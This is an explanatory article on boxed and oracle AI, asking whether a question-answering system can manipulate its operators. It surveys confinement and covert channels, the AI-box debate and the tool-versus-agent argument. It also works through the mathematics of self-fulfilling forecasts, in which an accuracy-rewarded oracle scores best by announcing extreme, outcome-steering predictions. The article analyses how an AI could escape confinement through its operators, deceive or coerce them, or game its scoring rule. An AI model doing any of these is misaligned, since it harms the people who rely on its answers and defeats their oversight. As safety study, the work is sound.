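# Boxed AI and oracle AI: can a system that only answers questions manipulate its operators?

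## What a boxed AI and an oracle AI are

A boxed AI is an AI system that its builders have isolated from the outside world, both physically and in software, except for one restricted channel. An oracle AI is a system designed to affect the world only by answering questions. AI safety researchers have proposed both as ways to get useful work from a system they do not fully trust. Either kind can still affect the world through people who read its output and act on it.

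Suppose a health ministry official sits down at a computer in a locked room. The computer has no network connection and controls no machinery; it only takes typed questions and displays written answers. The official asks whether the country will run short of a certain antibiotic before spring. The computer answers that stocks will run out in February, gives supporting figures on factory output, and adds that a live feed of pharmacy orders would make the estimate more precise. The computer has only displayed text, and the official can now order more of the antibiotic from abroad, publish the forecast, ask a technician to connect the feed, or do nothing.

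The official is an operator, meaning someone who asks the AI questions, reads its answers, and can act on them or change its access.

### A limit on channels and a limit on function

A boxed AI can be built for any purpose, but its channels to the outside world are limited by controls on cables, ports and permissions. An oracle AI is limited in function: it only answers questions, though it may answer them for any number of people.

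Much of the literature does not clearly separate boxed AI from oracle AI. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses "Oracle" for a boxed AI that can affect its surroundings only by answering questions over a single output channel. Stuart Armstrong's earlier *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also defines oracles as confined AIs. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, lists building an oracle as one method of boxing. Combining the two limits makes sense, since a system that only answers questions loses little when its builders disconnect it from the network, but a system can have one limit without the other.

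| | Only answers questions | Also takes actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Boxed** | The ministry's sealed machine | An agent that writes and runs programs on an isolated test computer |
| **Open** | A question-answering service that anyone can use over the internet | An agent with a browser, an email account and money to spend |

The boxed agent can do a lot, but if the isolation holds, its mistakes affect only the test computer. The open oracle can do very little itself, though millions of people may read what it writes. A sealed laboratory machine also has only a handful of operators, some with the authority to change its wiring. The operators of a public service are its users, and almost none of them can decide what it connects to, but all of them can act on what they read.

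A box is a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do regardless of its goals. Designers can build an oracle the same way, by blocking every output except answers. They can also try motivational control, which means shaping the AI's goals so that it has no reason to cause harm. The distinction matters because a system that only answers questions because its other outputs are blocked may still have goals that go well beyond answering them.

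### Where the two ideas come from

Confinement began as a problem in computer security. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data and fears that the program will pass the data to its owner. Lampson wanted to prevent the program from transmitting information to any other program "except its caller". The program could leave a file where its owner would find it. It could hide a few bits in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary its pace of computing so that another program could read a message from the load on the machine. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the load a covert one. Where closing a covert channel was impractical, he suggested limiting its capacity. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much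 information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because a strategic sender can use a single bit to convey the most damaging fact.

Lampson exempts output that reaches the caller because the caller is the party being protected, and producing that output is the program's job. The caller of a boxed AI is its operator, and the concern is that the output could manipulate the operator. Lampson did see that a program might injure its customer by not performing as advertised, but he set that problem aside because he knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He observed that a cheated customer at least has the incorrect outputs as evidence. That evidence is less useful when the customer cannot tell an incorrect output from a correct one. The health official, for example, cannot check the forecast until February, which may be too late to help.

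The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy traces AI confinement directly to Lampson. In *The AI containment problem*, he gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel, and a cooling fan that the AI could speed up and slow down in Morse code as an example of a covert one. Engineers can remove the AI's control of the fan, but they have to keep the terminal because the machine would serve no purpose without it.

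By 2002 the argument had moved to the person at that terminal. In the mailing-list post *AI-Box Experiments*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002), a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute, set down a conversation he expected readers to recognise. One speaker proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware with a single communications channel to its programmers. The other replies that a mind both faster and better than a human one "can probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The first answers, "I can always just say no." Neither questions the security of the hardware. Both arguments are thin, because the second speaker infers power over a listener from superior thinking without describing any means, and the first offers only a failure to imagine what the AI could say. Yudkowsky proposed to settle the matter with a role-playing game in which a "gatekeeper", an operator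 with sole power to release the AI, talks to a person playing the machine.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up the philosopher David Chalmers's problem of how to develop very advanced AI inside a simulated world from which nothing leaks. A strictly leakproof world would be safe but useless, because anyone who observed it would learn something from it, and that would be a leak. A leakproof design would also keep human texts away from the AI, since an AI that knew nothing about people would have a hard time working out how to persuade them. Developers of today's language models have done the opposite and trained them on enormous quantities of human writing. Yampolskiy proposed a confinement protocol to delay harm, but described long-term, secure confinement as unlikely.

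The oracle got its standard place in a classification from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorts advanced AIs by what they do. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises the scheme:

- An oracle does nothing but answer questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another.
- A sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range.

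Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. A commenter on the guide suggested industrial robots as present-day genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately bring about. If an official carries out every recommendation an oracle makes without reading it critically, the official and the oracle together amount to a genie. Restricting a system to answering questions is therefore only as effective as the operator's judgement.

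Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be a tool with no goals, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Yudkowsky had objected to the first possibility in a passage that the guide reprints. He argued that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and then pick a correct answer from a vast number of possible ones. He seems right that good answers require search and selection, but it doesn't follow that the system selects answers by their effect on the reader, which is what would make it a manipulator.

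### What counts as manipulation

Asking whether an oracle can manipulate its operators is only useful if manipulation means something narrower than any influence on a person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divides it according to how it works. Rational persuasion has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person room to deliberate, so it succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Google DeepMind (2026) gives an example from health care in which one model supplies facts that help a person make a well-informed decision, while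 another uses fear to press the person into an ill-informed one.

In the ministry example, figures on stocks and factory output are rational persuasion, provided they are true and the official has time to examine them. A vivid picture of dying children, used to rush the order through before anybody checks the figures, is manipulation. An invented stock figure is deception, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. If the machine refused to give any more forecasts until the ministry connected the pharmacy feed, that would be closer to coercion, which they define as a forced restriction of a person's options. They also distinguish nudging, which influences people through the way choices are arranged, such as putting the largest order at the top of the list.

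Under this definition, an attempt at manipulation counts even if it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm because it is an attempt to subvert someone's deliberation, but outcome harm occurs only if the person changes course and is worse off for it. They point out that the European Union's AI Act is narrower, since it bans manipulative techniques only where significant harm results or is likely.

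The word "deliberately" in these definitions is hard to apply to a language model, because it is not clear what would show that the model meant to bypass someone's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem by counting manipulative cues in the model's text and separately measuring whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, neither of which requires judging the model's intent.

Earlier writing on oracles uses "manipulation" more loosely. Armstrong and O'Rourke write of oracles "manipulating users" and include blackmail and bribery among the means. Blackmail is coercion under the DeepMind definition, and an openly offered bribe need not get around anyone's reasoning. They also count news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles, because they feed readers stories that reinforce what those readers already think. That might qualify as exploiting a bias, or it might only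 be giving people what they asked for.

### What an answer can do

An answer can get the AI more access. Yudkowsky worried about this effect, and Armstrong and O'Rourke build their model around it. The remark about the pharmacy feed is a small example. The AI can end up released without anyone deciding to release it. Armstrong and O'Rourke include answers that subtly affect the world in ways that later lead to release. For example, an operator might build a device from the AI's blueprint without knowing what the device does.

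An answer can also steer a decision while the machine stays sealed, as when the official orders two million extra doses. This isn't sinister in itself, since people consult advisers to help them decide. Whether it is manipulation depends on how the answer steered the decision. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds the danger that people become dependent on the oracle. An official who has stopped checking the figures is easy to steer, even if nothing is trying to steer them.

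An answer can also change the outcome it predicts. The official publishes the forecast of a shortage, pharmacists read it and stockpile, and the antibiotic runs out in January. If the ministry had quietly imported more instead, there would have been no shortage and the forecast would have looked wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a predicted rise in a share price that comes true because investors act on the prediction. They write that the worst questions to put to an oracle whose answers people read are those where naming an unlikely possibility is enough to make it likely. Every sentence of such an answer may be honest, but there is a problem if the system is rewarded for accuracy and can choose which self-fulfilling forecast to announce.

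A system can produce any of the three effects by giving its operators good reasons or by bypassing their reasoning, and a safeguard against one effect may not prevent another. For example, if a ministry welded the case shut and permanently banned new connections, the order for two million doses would still go out.

### Where current systems stand

Consumer chatbots began as systems that only answered questions. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it returned text to its users, so it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. It was in effect an oracle that anyone with an internet connection could consult. The leading models of 2026 still answer questions, but they also search the web, run code and operate other software through tools. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Google executives Richardson and King (2026) date the shift to 2025, when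 they say AI became a "proactive partner". They are describing their own company's business, but few people would dispute the direction of the change.

As a result, the word "oracle" now describes how a model is deployed. Lampson made a similar point about confinement, which he said is not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint imposed when it runs. The same model can be an oracle in a chat window with its tools switched off and an agent in a programmer's terminal, so a firm that wants an oracle mostly gets one by withholding tools from a model that could use them. People still spend a great deal of time with such models in plain conversation. Akbulut and colleagues studied Gemini 3 Pro, a newer, tool-using Google model, in that setting. Participants in their experimental groups chatted with it for at least five turns, then decided for themselves what to do.

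## The argument that answers alone can give an AI influence

The best-known case that a sealed, question-answering machine could still be dangerous comes from three researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, thought that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still dangerous. They argued in prose, and their reasoning comes down to four premises:

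1. The AI prefers some states of the world to others.
2. It models its readers well enough to predict how they will respond to different answers.
3. Its answers change what those readers do.
4. No wall blocks the content of an answer.

If all four hold, the AI has a reason and a way to steer the world towards the states it prefers without leaving its box. Here, "prefers" means that the process for picking answers favours ones that lead to particular results, whether or not the AI feels anything.

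Premise 4 is close to true by definition, for the same reason that a strictly leakproof world would be useless. A builder could add a filter that checks every answer and stops the harmful ones, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof concerns arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out a filter for a narrow class of answers, such as the name of a month. Even the name of a month has content that can affect what people do, since a health official who reads "February" will order differently from one who reads "June".

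Premise 3 has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that answers change what people do in the way that good advice does, which is true of any useful oracle. The strong reading is that answers can lead people to do things they would reject if they reasoned properly, such as connecting the machine to a network against standing orders. The claim that a boxed AI could persuade its operators to release it depends on the strong reading. Tests of the strong reading include role-playing games in which a person plays the boxed AI, controlled trials of persuasion, and studies of how people use chatbots in everyday life.

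Training experiments bear on premise 2 because they show what a model learns about the people who judge its answers. They also bear on premise 1, since a model rewarded for approval may learn to choose answers for the reactions they get. Mathematical models of self-fulfilling predictions test premise 1 more directly, by showing whether a system rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to prefer some outcomes over others. Most proposals for safer oracles are meant to make premise 1 false or to limit what the AI can do if premise 2 is true.

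### The weaknesses of operators

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also identified error, ambition and rivalry between projects as sources of trouble among the people around the oracle.

An operator can misread an answer, skip a check at the end of a long shift, or plug in the wrong cable, and habit makes such errors more likely. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, points out that people who receive an AI's advice may lack the time, confidence or motivation to verify it, particularly once the AI has built up a good record. He also cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedure to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes. Following a machine's recommendation would protect them even better. An official who follows a mistaken antibiotic forecast can point to the forecast, a defence they would not have if they overruled it and turned out to be wrong.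 An AI could therefore end up dictating decisions even though its box remains intact.

An oracle could influence its operators by offering them something they want. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world", and that genuine altruism is no defence, because the offer might be an end to poverty, war and disease. If so, choosing operators for their good character could backfire, since those who most want to help others would have the strongest reason to open the box. Armstrong also asks readers to imagine themselves as the boxed AI, and says most people can think of three or four plausible ways out. This is weak evidence, because plans that seem plausible often fail. The only experiments he offers in support are Yudkowsky's role-playing games.

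Rivalry affects a whole project at once. A team that believes a competitor is a few weeks ahead has reason to ask bigger questions and check fewer of the answers. This can happen without any action by the AI, but an AI that modelled the team well could make it worse by mentioning the competitor at the right moment.

### Questions about bulldozers and questions about the economy

To limit these dangers, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise operators to ask narrow questions, prefer checkable answers and reversible actions, and avoid long, undirected conversation.

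A question about a bulldozer can meet all of these conditions. Suppose engineers ask an oracle to design a blade that moves more soil on the same fuel. They can inspect the design, build one, test it in an empty quarry, and scrap it if it performs badly. A question about how to manage the world economy meets none of them. Nobody can test the policy in isolation first. Billions of people will respond to it, some of them because they have read the oracle's answer, and if it causes a depression, abandoning the advice won't undo the damage.

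The advice against undirected conversation follows from premise 2. Every remark an operator makes gives the AI information about that operator, and every extra turn gives it another chance to learn what the operator responds to. Keeping answers short and resetting the system after each one reduce the same risk. Many people now have the kind of conversation this advice warns against, talking to consumer chatbots for hours about their work and their marriages.

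Checking an oracle's answers is difficult. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could eventually solve for themselves, then testing a random sample of the answers. He would have the operators choose the sample after the AI has answered, so that it cannot behave well only on the tests. He thinks a thousand tests would give a fairly good estimate of the AI's trustworthiness. That is right for ordinary errors, but the tests could easily miss a rare, well-chosen lie. If one answer in ten thousand is harmful, a random sample of a thousand has only about a one in ten chance of including a harmful one. The method also rules out questions that people could never solve alone, which are a large part of the reason for building an oracle. Some mathematical problems are an exception because their answers are hard to find but easy to check.

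Another option is to run the AI inside a simulated world, or several nested ones, so that it never learns about its real operators. The aim is to make premise 2 false. This could work for the bulldozer, because the simulation only has to include things like soil, steel and diesel fuel. It fails for the economy, because an oracle cannot predict the effects of a rise in interest rates unless it knows how people borrow, panic and vote. Its builders therefore have to supply the knowledge of human behaviour that they built the simulation to keep out. The operators' questions also reveal information. Armstrong warns that a very capable AI could deduce a great deal from any question, and that its operators could not calculate how much they had revealed. He considers simulated worlds useful mainly for a technical AI that answers technical questions.

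One reader of Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* (2012) proposed an AI that receives only a set of axioms and a statement to prove, and returns to its initial state after every problem. Another replied that such systems only become interesting once they know some physics, and could become very dangerous once they know enough about human beings. The exchange illustrates how knowledge can make a system both more useful and more dangerous, although the reply understates the value of a system that only does mathematics.

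### What each safeguard closes

Builders can combine all of the following safeguards.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Route it leaves open | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Escape over cables, radio or a network | The content of answers | Box; for an oracle, only if it is also boxed |
| No mechanical manipulators | Direct action with robot arms or factory machines | Getting people to build or do things | Both |
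| Virtual worlds | Knowledge of the real operators | Any question that requires knowledge of people | Box, including a boxed oracle with technical questions |
| Restricted questions | Long persuasion, and answers that nobody can check | A harmful answer to a permitted question | Oracle, if someone controls what people ask |
| Motivational control | The AI's reason to manipulate | Misuse by owners, and mistakes in specifying the goal | Both |

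*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends physical isolation in every case. The AI might sit in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with high explosives around it and a concrete bunker on top. Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions. He writes that an AI might conceivably use a blinking light to hack a very advanced lock, but it could not kick down a wall without limbs. These measures are worth having because they leave the AI no way out except through its operators, but they do not address premises 1 to 3.

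Motivational control is the only safeguard in the table that removes the reason to manipulate, and Armstrong expected the largest gains from further work on it. He described three approaches, each with difficulties. Builders can write rules, but even "stay in the box" is hard to define, since the rule must let waste heat escape but forbid the AI from building a laser that burns through the wall. They can specify a goal mathematically, which makes it easier to check that the AI is following it, but nobody knows how to write down a suitable goal. They can also train the AI with human feedback, which is much easier to do, but the result is much harder to verify.

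Armstrong warned that feedback also teaches the AI social engineering, because the AI learns which responses earn a reward and builds a detailed model of the people who give the rewards. Companies now rely heavily on human feedback to make their chatbots helpful and safe. If Armstrong is right, a method that people use to make premise 1 false also helps to make premise 2 true.

### The objection that a tool has no goals

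Most of this matters only if premise 1 is true, and Holden Karnofsky thought that nobody had given a good reason to believe it. In May 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The part about goals circulated separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012).

His main example is Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program is not trying to increase any quantity in the world, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

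Karnofsky then describes two kinds of program, both of which calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives to it. The tool has no instruction to maximise P in the world, and Karnofsky calls it a category error to describe such a program as wanting something. Programmers can leave out the step of acting wherever they can separate it from the calculation.

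He applied this to *Thinking inside the box*, complaining that it treated an oracle as an "agent trapped in a box". A tool isn't trapped, because it isn't trying to reach anything outside. It may misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. If it could do better with more data, it could print a proposal for collecting them. On this view, the ministry machine's remark about the pharmacy feed is an honest report of where the forecast is uncertain. Drexler (2019) later made a related complaint in *Reframing Superintelligence*, that studies of superintelligent systems have typically assumed the system is the mind of a rational, goal-directed agent.

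The replies focused on the summary. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that when the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. An oracle might name a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no person could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The program therefore has to choose what to tell people, and it needs some criterion for a good explanation. If the criterion is that users should end up with accurate beliefs, the program has to model its users and select explanations by their effect on those beliefs.

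Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone at no cost, and the prediction was accurate.

Armstrong says in *Tools versus agents* that the ability to summarise is nearly the entire problem. A complicated plan might consist of thousands of payments, emails and computer commands, and the user would judge it by a one-paragraph description. He also argues that a search for effective plans will favour those that people never want to stop, because a plan that people would abandon halfway does not achieve its goal. An AI with no preferences of its own might still produce plans he calls "seductive".

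Whether this follows depends on what the program scores, as commenters on both Karnofsky's and Armstrong's posts noticed. A program can score a plan by what would happen if people carried it out, or by what will happen once people see it. Suppose the ministry asks for a plan to deal with the antibiotic shortage, and a plan saves nobody if the minister turns it down. Rationing would save 100 lives, but there is only a 10% chance that the minister will agree to it. Emergency imports would save 60 lives, and the chance of agreement is 90%.

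If the program scores each plan as though the ministry will follow it, rationing wins by 100 lives to 60. If it scores each plan by what will happen after it displays the plan, rationing is worth 10 lives on average (10% of 100) and imports are worth 54 (90% of 60), so imports win. Under the second method, wording also affects the score. If a frightening presentation raised the chance of agreement on rationing to 70%, that version would score 70 and the program would choose it.

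Karnofsky's tool uses the first method, and he is right that such a program has no reason to manipulate anyone. But a program that uses the second method meets premise 1 even if nobody meant to give it a goal. Today's chatbots combine elements of both. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) describes how ChatGPT learned first by imitating human text, then from examples of dialogue, and finally from human feedback. Imitation looks a lot like Karnofsky's tool. Feedback scores an answer by how a person reacts to it, which is the second method, although the reaction is usually a rater's immediate judgement rather than a distant state of the world. This supports a mild version of premise 1, but not the much stronger version needed to conclude that an AI would have a settled plan to leave its box.

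### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a tool AI has no reason to manipulate anyone, people may want to turn it into an agent. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent and more economically valuable than tools. The "want" in the title refers to the incentives of the people who build and buy the systems.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If human approval takes half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even infinitely fast software can at most double the speed of the process unless the human is removed.

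Human oversight can also lose its value as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also mostly want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and would be happier if the car drove itself.

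Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run, and how long to spend on a problem. Gwern offers a short proof that agents cannot perform worse than tools. An agent can always choose only to communicate, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever acting helps. As he notes, the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also compares only performance, and a hospital might reasonably choose a weaker system that never acts alone if the law made it pay for an agent's mistakes. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure to build agents to remain.

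Karnofsky argues against premise 1. If he is right, premise 2 is much less worrying, because a good model of the reader is harmless in a system with no reason to exploit it. Gwern's economic argument gives a reason to think that an oracle's owners will not keep it as an oracle for long. It does not address any of the four premises or give a reason to think that an oracle will manipulate people.

Two other points in his essay do bear on the premises. He suggests that an intelligent tool will contain search and planning processes that might themselves arrive at dangerous subgoals, which would support premise 1. He thought this possibility was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, could imitate agents. Imitating an agent in text is still far from having a stable preference about the world, but because of it, knowing that a system was built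 only to predict is less reassuring than it was in 2012.

He also uses Karnofsky's Google Maps example to argue against him. When drivers follow the directions, traffic shifts, and a road that was clear a few minutes ago fills up. Finding the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for everyone. So Google Maps satisfies premise 3 on its weak reading, and influences a whole city without having a goal. Karnofsky's example shows that a useful program need not have a motive to deceive, but not that such a program has no influence on the world.

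*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* looked back after eleven years at who had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like generative AI, but judged that Gwern was winning because people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. The spread of tool-using models since then seems to have settled the economic question in Gwern's favour. It does not settle Premise 1, because a company can attach a browser to a model whether or not the model has preferences about the world.

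### Harm without manipulation

An oracle could satisfy every one of Karnofsky's conditions and still help its owners seize power. Suppose a general asks an honest oracle which officers would join a coup, which of the others distrust each other, and which clause of the constitution would delay the courts the longest. By answering accurately, the oracle helps the general plan a coup without bypassing anyone's reasoning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how power-seekers can succeed through strategic skill, by playing adversaries off against one another, exploiting loopholes and rigging rules in their own favour. An oracle could supply that skill to someone who lacks it.

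One of the best arguments for oracles relies on a property that makes this problem worse. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, because people with opposed values could all agree that it should stay in its box and answer accurately. An autonomous AI would need values, and people would fight over whose values to use. Armstrong says that the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant for a safe oracle. That makes the oracle simpler to specify, but it also means the oracle would give both men equally accurate answers.

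Builders could make the oracle refuse some questions, but then they would have to decide whose plans deserve help, and would again face the argument over values. Boxing does not help either, because it protects the public from the machine but can limit its advice to the few people with access to the room.

The other danger comes from outside the project, because a box does not constrain an AI that somebody else has built. Sotala lists reasons why people might release an AI deliberately. They might want the profit, fear losing to a competitor, think it wrong to confine a machine, or feel sure that this one is harmless. Desperate people, such as those close to death or losing a war, could rationally release an AI for a small chance that it would save them. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) also includes criminal and terrorist motives,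 and the possibility that the AI's creators would go as far as putting it in charge of a major corporation.

Profit and competition seem the most likely of these, and finance offers a small precedent. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. Other firms knew that automated trading could fail on this scale, but kept using it because it was profitable.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) concludes that even a foolproof method of control would have to be enforced worldwide, because governments and companies would be tempted to loosen it to get ahead of their rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that cautious competitors may lower their own standards to keep up. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes the view that market forces will probably push firms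 to release models that they know internally are likely to cause outsized harms. These judgements don't establish how often firms will do so, but the rush to turn chatbots into agents makes it plausible that they sometimes will.

Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument and was not persuaded that it counted against tools. He wrote that a programmer who unleashes an agent to gain power is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and is unlikely to slow down for a theory of how to make an agent friendly. He concluded that the appropriate response was to use security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That seems right, and it applies to boxes and oracles as well. A laboratory can control its own network connections, questions and training methods, but it takes a law or an agreement to stop another laboratory from connecting its AI to the internet.

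## Mathematical models of predictions that change what they predict

An oracle rewarded only for correct forecasts can have a reason to prefer some outcomes to others. Some futures are easier to forecast, and if the oracle's answers affect events, it can raise its score by making events more predictable. It could therefore have a reason to prefer a shortage of antibiotics to a full warehouse if the shortage were easier to forecast, so premise 1 can be true even when accuracy is the only goal the oracle was given.

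A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts once people read it. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning in 2020, though economists had argued since the 1920s about whether public forecasts could be reliable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an automated credit score that stops working because customers rearrange their finances to suit it.

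### Why accuracy normally rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecast a score based on the outcome, and the forecaster tries to maximize that score. The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

The quadratic score is a simple example. Suppose the ministry's oracle announces a probability p of a shortage. Let Y be 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's score is 1 − (Y − p)². A forecast of 100% scores 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.75 either way.

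To see that this rule is strictly proper, let q be the true probability. The oracle loses (1 − p)² with probability q, and p² with probability 1 − q. Its expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the forecast has no effect on the outcome, the oracle controls p but not q. It can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q, so the honest forecast scores best.

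The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is. It is 0.25 when the true probability, q, is 50%, and falls to zero as the event becomes certain to happen or not to happen. The proof works only because the oracle cannot change this term.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

Now suppose pharmacists stockpile more when the oracle announces a higher probability p of a shortage, so that the true probability becomes φ(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The true probability is 20% if the oracle announces 0%, and rises by six percentage points for every ten that the oracle adds to its forecast.

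A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate once the oracle has announced it. Here it must satisfy p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the only fixed point is p = 0.5. Substituting φ(p) for q gives an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2p(1 − p).

| Announced | True probability once announced | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.7625 |
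| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.01 | 0.7625 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

The only honest forecast scores worst. An oracle that announces 100% loses 0.04 for being wrong by 20 percentage points but saves 0.09 because the event is now easier to predict. Forecasts of 0% and 100% score the same, although the first leaves the country with a one-in-five chance of a shortage and the second with a four-in-five chance. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never produce a self-fulfilling forecast.

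The example assumes a strong influence. If each percentage point added to the forecast raised the true probability by less than half a point, and the fixed point were still 50%, an honest forecast would score best. This result depends on the fixed point being exactly 50%. Suppose it is 70%, and each point added to the forecast raises the probability by only a fifth of a point. The highest-scoring forecast is then about 77%, at which the true probability is 71%. There is still an incentive to exaggerate, but it is tiny, since doing so raises the expected score only from 0.790 to 0.793.

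### Systems that optimise and systems that retrain

Whether an oracle responds to this incentive depends on how it makes its forecasts. An optimiser predicts the effects of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest expected score, which in the worked example is 0% or 100%.

A learner might instead publish the same forecast over many seasons, count how often shortages followed, and adopt that frequency as its next forecast. If it starts by forecasting 100%, shortages follow 80% of the time. Forecasting 80% lowers the frequency to 68%, and forecasting 68% lowers it to 60.8%. Each round removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 50%, the honest forecast. The learner ends up there, even though every other forecast has a higher expected score, because it only matches the frequency it observes and never compares forecasts by their effects.

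Both systems can use the same scoring rule, so an operator cannot tell from the rule alone whether an oracle will steer. That depends on how the system is trained. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that several kinds of repeated retraining lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. The fixed point the system reaches then depends on accidents such as where it started.

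*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same process in a general form. The outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model (0.2 in the example) and a part that depends on the last forecast, p (0.6 times p). Retraining converges if the feedback coefficient, here 0.6, is between −1 and 1, and the fixed point in the example is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Operators could also estimate the coefficient by comparing successive changes in the forecast. In the example, the forecast fell by 20 points, from 100% to 80%, and then by 12 points, to 68%, which gives 12/20 = 0.6. This works only if the influence stays constant and there are enough outcomes after each forecast to estimate their frequency well.

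Strong feedback is harder to deal with. Hardt's example is a video platform that shows a video more prominently when it predicts that people will watch it for longer. If quality accounts for two minutes of viewing and every predicted minute adds 1.2 more, the predictions grow without limit with each retraining, and the only fixed point is minus ten minutes. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge. With one such penalty, the predictions would still be proportional to quality, but the platform would predict 2.5 minutes when people actually watched for five.

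Retraining can also cycle between predictions. If announcing a probability p makes the true probability 1 − p, a learner that starts at 20% moves to 80%, then back to 20%, and never reaches the fixed point at 50%.

Nor is it safe to assume that a system is a simple learner because its designers meant it to be one. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody trains a model on the effects of its forecasts:

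- The model may search among possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, either by design or because it learned to.
- Developers or markets may keep the models with the best records, including any that did well by steering.
- A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once it can affect outcomes.
- Developers may build powerful models with some method other than gradient-based training.

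The danger from selection is easy to overlook. A company could train ten oracles on past data, publish forecasts from all of them for a year, and keep the most accurate. If one happened to favour extreme forecasts, the company would probably keep it without noticing why it had done well.

### Changing the scoring rule

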